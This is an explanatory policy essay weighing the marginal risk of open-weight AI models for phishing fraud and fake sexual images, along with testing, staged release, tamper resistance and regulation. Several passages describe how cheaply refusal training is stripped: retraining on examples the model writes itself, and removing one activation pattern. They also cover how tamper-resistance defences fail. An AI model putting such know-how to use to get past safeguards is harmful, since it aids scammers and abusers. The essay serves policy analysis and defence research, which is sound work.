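A fraudster posing as a timber supplier wants an email announcing new bank details. People wrote such emails long before chatbots existed, and an ordinary chatbot will now write one because the request looks innocent. Existing defences don't depend on who wrote the message. Kapoor and colleagues point out that email filters work on phishing written by people and by AI. A clerk who phones the supplier on a number she already has will also discover the fraud.

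A newly released open-weight model would give a scammer much the same phishing email he can already get. It would help him more if he described the fraud openly, since AISI found that models without guardrails gave substantially more help with such requests. But he could already download an older model that someone else had stripped of its refusals, so the marginal risk of one more text model is probably low for short phishing messages.

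This result depends on what fraudsters can already use. If AI companies became very good at catching fraudsters' accounts, the marginal risk of open models would increase, because they would offer something that closed models no longer did. A new open model could also add risk by doing something older ones can't, such as holding convincing conversations with hundreds of victims at once on a cheap computer.

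The same steps give a different result for models that people alter to make sexual images of real people. People already made such fakes with Photoshop before generative AI, and by 2020 a Telegram bot based on earlier techniques had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. But open image models let people train a version on one particular person, which anyone could then use without Photoshop skills. Kapoor and colleagues cite several real incidents and judge the marginal risk considerable. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight models have also become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

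Defences against fake nudes are also weaker. A clerk can check an invoice before paying it, but the person in a fake nude often learns about it only after others have seen it. Social media sites can remove known images, and the nonprofit Stop NCII coordinates this, but it doesn't help much when people share images in encrypted chats. Many of the models run on a phone or laptop, so Kapoor and colleagues think it is too late to stop them spreading, but they think sites could stop distributing versions made specifically for this abuse.

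The estimate covers open image models as a group, but a developer has to decide whether to release one more. People will keep making fake nudes with the models already on their laptops, whatever the developer does. A new model adds risk mainly if its pictures are more realistic, it is easier to alter, or it can do something new, such as make video. Grok, a closed product with very few restrictions, further complicates the comparison because it made open-weight models look less harmful relative to closed ones without making anyone safer.

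### The case for restricting releases

Nobody can recall published weights, because users can keep passing copies to one another. Limiting downloads to approved people doesn't reliably contain them either. Meta tried this with its first LLaMA model in 2023, and the weights soon became available to practically anyone. Being unable to recall a model is a good reason for caution when nobody knows what it can do, but not for withholding one that adds nothing to what people can already download, because those older models can't be recalled either.

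Removing refusal training is also cheap. In a November 2026 report, the House Homeland Security Committee put the cost for one leading Chinese model at a few thousand dollars of computing. Tse and colleagues note that an attacker doesn't have to write the harmful examples used to retrain the model, because he can get the model to produce them. Companies can also weaken a model's refusals by accident when they fine-tune it on harmless material.

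Jailbreaks also get past the refusals of closed models, as defenders of open release point out, but the company running a closed model can fix a jailbreak and ban the user. A better argument for open release, at least for fraud, is that refusal training never blocked most of what scammers ask for. Removing that training helps someone who wants malware or a fake nude much more than someone who wants a message translated into Indonesian.

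Developers also can't monitor what people do with published weights, but a company that hosts a model can monitor its own customers. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, so most offenders who want one would probably use a host. This helps only if the host looks for abuse, and a small company that competes on privacy and price may prefer not to.

The remaining argument is that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so abilities that companies guard today may soon be available without guardrails. Estimates of the gap vary. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites one from the research institute Epoch AI, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives another based on outside data. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports AISI's own results for hacking.

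| Ability | Open-weight models compared | Estimated gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | leading models | 6 to 12 months | Epoch AI |
| General | leading models | 4 to 8 months | AISI |
| Hacking | models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months | AISI |
| Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Writing exploits | Z.AI's newest model in September 2026 | about 5 months | US developer cited by the House Homeland Security Committee |

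An exploit is a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. The model in the last row reportedly matched Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release in April.

These figures suggest the gap has narrowed, but not that open models will always catch up after a predictable delay. AISI cautions that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jump in hacking ability that closed models made in April. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a joint British and American test in which Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was well behind the best American models at writing exploits. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from helping.

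A gap of a few months is a serious concern for hacking because a new ability can expose millions of computers before anyone fixes them. Scammers, however, don't need the newest models to write their emails.

### The case for releasing

If fraudsters mostly use ChatGPT and other hosted models, restricting downloads of open-weight models would not prevent most AI-written fraud. Evidence from underground markets supports this argument, but it is stronger evidence that offenders use closed models than that few of them run their own.

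Supporters of restriction reply that offenders may avoid open-weight models only because those models are worse, and will switch as the gap closes. This seems plausible for people who write programs. Forum members took up Claude in 2026 even though weaker models were free to download, and many of them might leave once a downloadable model worked as well. The argument is less convincing for scammers, who could have translated many of their messages with open-weight models but used ChatGPT anyway, probably because it was easier. They would have more reason to leave if their accounts kept getting banned, but there is little evidence on how often bans make offenders switch.

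It would be a useful warning sign if scammers moved to downloaded models for simple tasks such as translation. They don't need better quality for those tasks, so the move would suggest they were avoiding detection.

A lack of hardware or skill also limits how many people run their own models. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who rely on ready-made tools, from skilled developers, professional teams and groups with resources comparable to an AI company's. They think the risk from the largest open-weight models comes mainly from well-resourced groups. But a skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and publish a smaller or easier-to-use version, so ordinary users don't need the same skills.

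An offender who uses a hosted model doesn't need his own hardware, and hosting can be very cheap. In AISI's hacking tests, a long run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 at advertised prices, compared with an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. But he gives up some secrecy, because the host can see his requests. Restrictions on weights would therefore most affect offenders who are willing to accept extra work or weaker results to avoid being seen.

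Older weights will stay available whether or not developers release new ones. For phishing text, this is a nearly decisive argument that a new release adds little risk, because the older models are already good enough. The argument is weaker for abilities that are still improving, such as live voice conversation or realistic video, because the newest model may be the first that works well enough to fool people. Each release also strengthens the argument, so a developer could use it to justify releasing almost any model as long as someone else had already published a slightly worse one.

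Open weights also help defenders and researchers. A bank that can't send customers' messages to an outside company could run an open model as a scam filter on its own servers. Researchers can keep using the same open model to check one another's results, while companies regularly retire closed ones. Thinking Machines points out that examining open weights helped scientists learn how shallow refusal training is. In one case, they found that removing a single pattern in a model's internal activity switched off its refusals. Attackers can use such findings too, but developers need them to build safeguards that are harder to remove.

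Some of these benefits don't require publishing the weights. A company could let approved researchers examine a model, or let a bank fine-tune one through a hosted service. But the company would then decide who gets access and could withdraw it, which many users of open models want to avoid. Kapoor and colleagues also leave this trade-off open, because their six steps measure added harm but don't weigh it against added benefits.

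### Testing and staged release

Before releasing a model, developers can remove its refusals, as an attacker would, and test what it can do. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss in 2025. On a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model and about the same as other leading open-weight models. Since those models were already available, OpenAI could argue that gpt-oss added little to what attackers could already do.

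Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded families of language models from 2025, and only gpt-oss came with a report on such tests. None mentioned staged release or training to resist tampering. Developers may have done more than they reported. Thinking Machines fine-tuned versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests and hired four outside organisations to look for problems. Its tests of the altered versions covered hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Those are the gravest risks, but the results provide little evidence about fraud. A useful fraud test would compare a model stripped of its safeguards with an ordinary chatbot on tasks such as running a long conversation with a victim.

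Staged release means widening access gradually, for instance from a few approved testers to a monitored public service and then to downloadable weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered approach between fully open and fully closed. Tse and colleagues give GLM-5.3 as an example. In August 2026, Z.AI let approved security partners evaluate it, then opened access more widely, and said it would publish the weights only after completing safety checks. This was probably the model that an American developer later described as comparable to Mythos Preview at writing exploits. If so, staging may have given defenders some time, but it didn't keep that ability out of the published weights.

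Delaying the release of a model's weights is valuable when defenders can use the time to fix software. It helps less against fraud, because there is no equivalent fix for a clerk whom a scammer might deceive. A developer could still use a monitored stage before release to learn whether scammers were using the model in unexpected ways, but this would help only if the developer was willing to delay the weights after finding a problem. Scammers who wanted to avoid monitoring could wait until the weights were available to download.

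### Models that resist alteration

A developer can also try to make a model less useful to someone who removes its refusals. The most promising method is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, because removing refusals can't expose knowledge the model never learned. In the best-known test, researchers removed documents relevant to biological threats before training, which used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that the resulting models resisted a larger amount of hostile fine-tuning than earlier studies had tried.

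Casper and colleagues report that the filter also removed many harmless documents, and that the model could still answer dangerous questions when given a textbook or scientific paper to read. OpenAI's attempt at filtering for gpt-oss didn't work. Filtering has worked best for whole scientific fields and poorly for general tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to refuse.

Filtering training data works poorly against fraud. A phishing email uses the same knowledge as an ordinary business letter, so a model that couldn't write one would struggle with the other. Sexual images are more distinct from harmless ones, so filtering might work better for image models. But someone could use LoRA to train a filtered image model on new pictures, and it isn't clear how much that extra work would discourage people when one person can share the result.

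Other methods try to make a finished model resist retraining. According to Casper and colleagues, developers of these defences often report that their models withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers tested the defences, the best resisted only several hundred fine-tuning steps. Each step adjusts the weights slightly and can use many examples, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Models that resisted retraining for longer tended to lose general knowledge or fluency. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

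Tamper-resistance methods showed little sign of a breakthrough in 2026. *TamperBench* (2026) provides a common test, with nine attacks run on 21 open-weight models, because results are hard to compare when each team chooses its own attacks and measurements. In November, Tse and colleagues still listed tamper resistance as an unsolved problem. They cite research in which training a model on just ten unrelated examples restored knowledge that had supposedly been removed. For now, these methods may delay a careless attacker, but a developer shouldn't rely on them when deciding whether to release a model.

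### Duties on websites and hosting companies

Rules could instead apply to the companies that distribute altered models or run them for customers. This would work better against fake sexual images than against fraud. A model trained to undress people in images, or to produce nudes of one actress, has a recognisable purpose, and a site can remove it without removing the general-purpose model it came from. The purpose of a language model that never refuses is harder to recognise, because scammers, novelists and safety researchers could all use one.

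Finding the right files is still difficult because people combine models, rename them and upload them again, often without the original licence's limits on use. Researchers can sometimes work out which model another came from by comparing weights, but doing this across a site like Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. Hidden marks in the weights could help, although fine-tuning or compressing a model can erase many of them.

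Companies that run models for customers can better detect fraud because they see the requests. Requiring them to know their customers and investigate reports of abuse would give them responsibilities similar to those of closed-model companies. This would not affect people who run models at home, but it could affect people who buy cheap hosted access to GLM or Qwen, without restricting downloads.

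### Current law and proposals

The European Union's AI Act exempts open models from some of its requirements unless they pose "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable general-purpose systems. According to Tse and colleagues, developers of those systems must evaluate them, test them against attacks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, even if the weights are open. A company that significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk can take on a provider's duties. These rules may lead to better testing, but they are unlikely to affect someone who removes the refusals from a small model at home and uses it for romance scams.

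In China, a national standards committee has called on developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, specify prohibited uses and warn users about risks. In general, it remains unclear who is responsible when someone alters an open-weight model and uses it to cause harm.

Several recent American proposals aim to increase the supply of open models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports on a bill to promote American models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a legal safe harbour for open weights. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that the US should develop safer open models rather than leave the field to China. He notes that most of the capable open models are already Chinese,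 so offenders could still download them if the US banned releases.

Unlike the fraud debate, the November report by the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party focuses on dependence. The chairmen worry that American companies are coming to rely on Chinese models that may behave unexpectedly and will be hard to replace. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises their 12 recommendations, which include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, and requiring a list of the AI components in a product.

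The closest example to financial crime in the report's foreword is a series of break-ins at South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This shows that open-weight models can play a part in serious attacks. To show marginal risk, investigators would also need to establish that the attacker couldn't have done the same with a closed model or an older open one.

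Rules for federal contractors would not stop a scammer from downloading Qwen. The chairmen also want an American open-weight programme, which could give businesses an alternative to Chinese models, but scammers could download the American models too.
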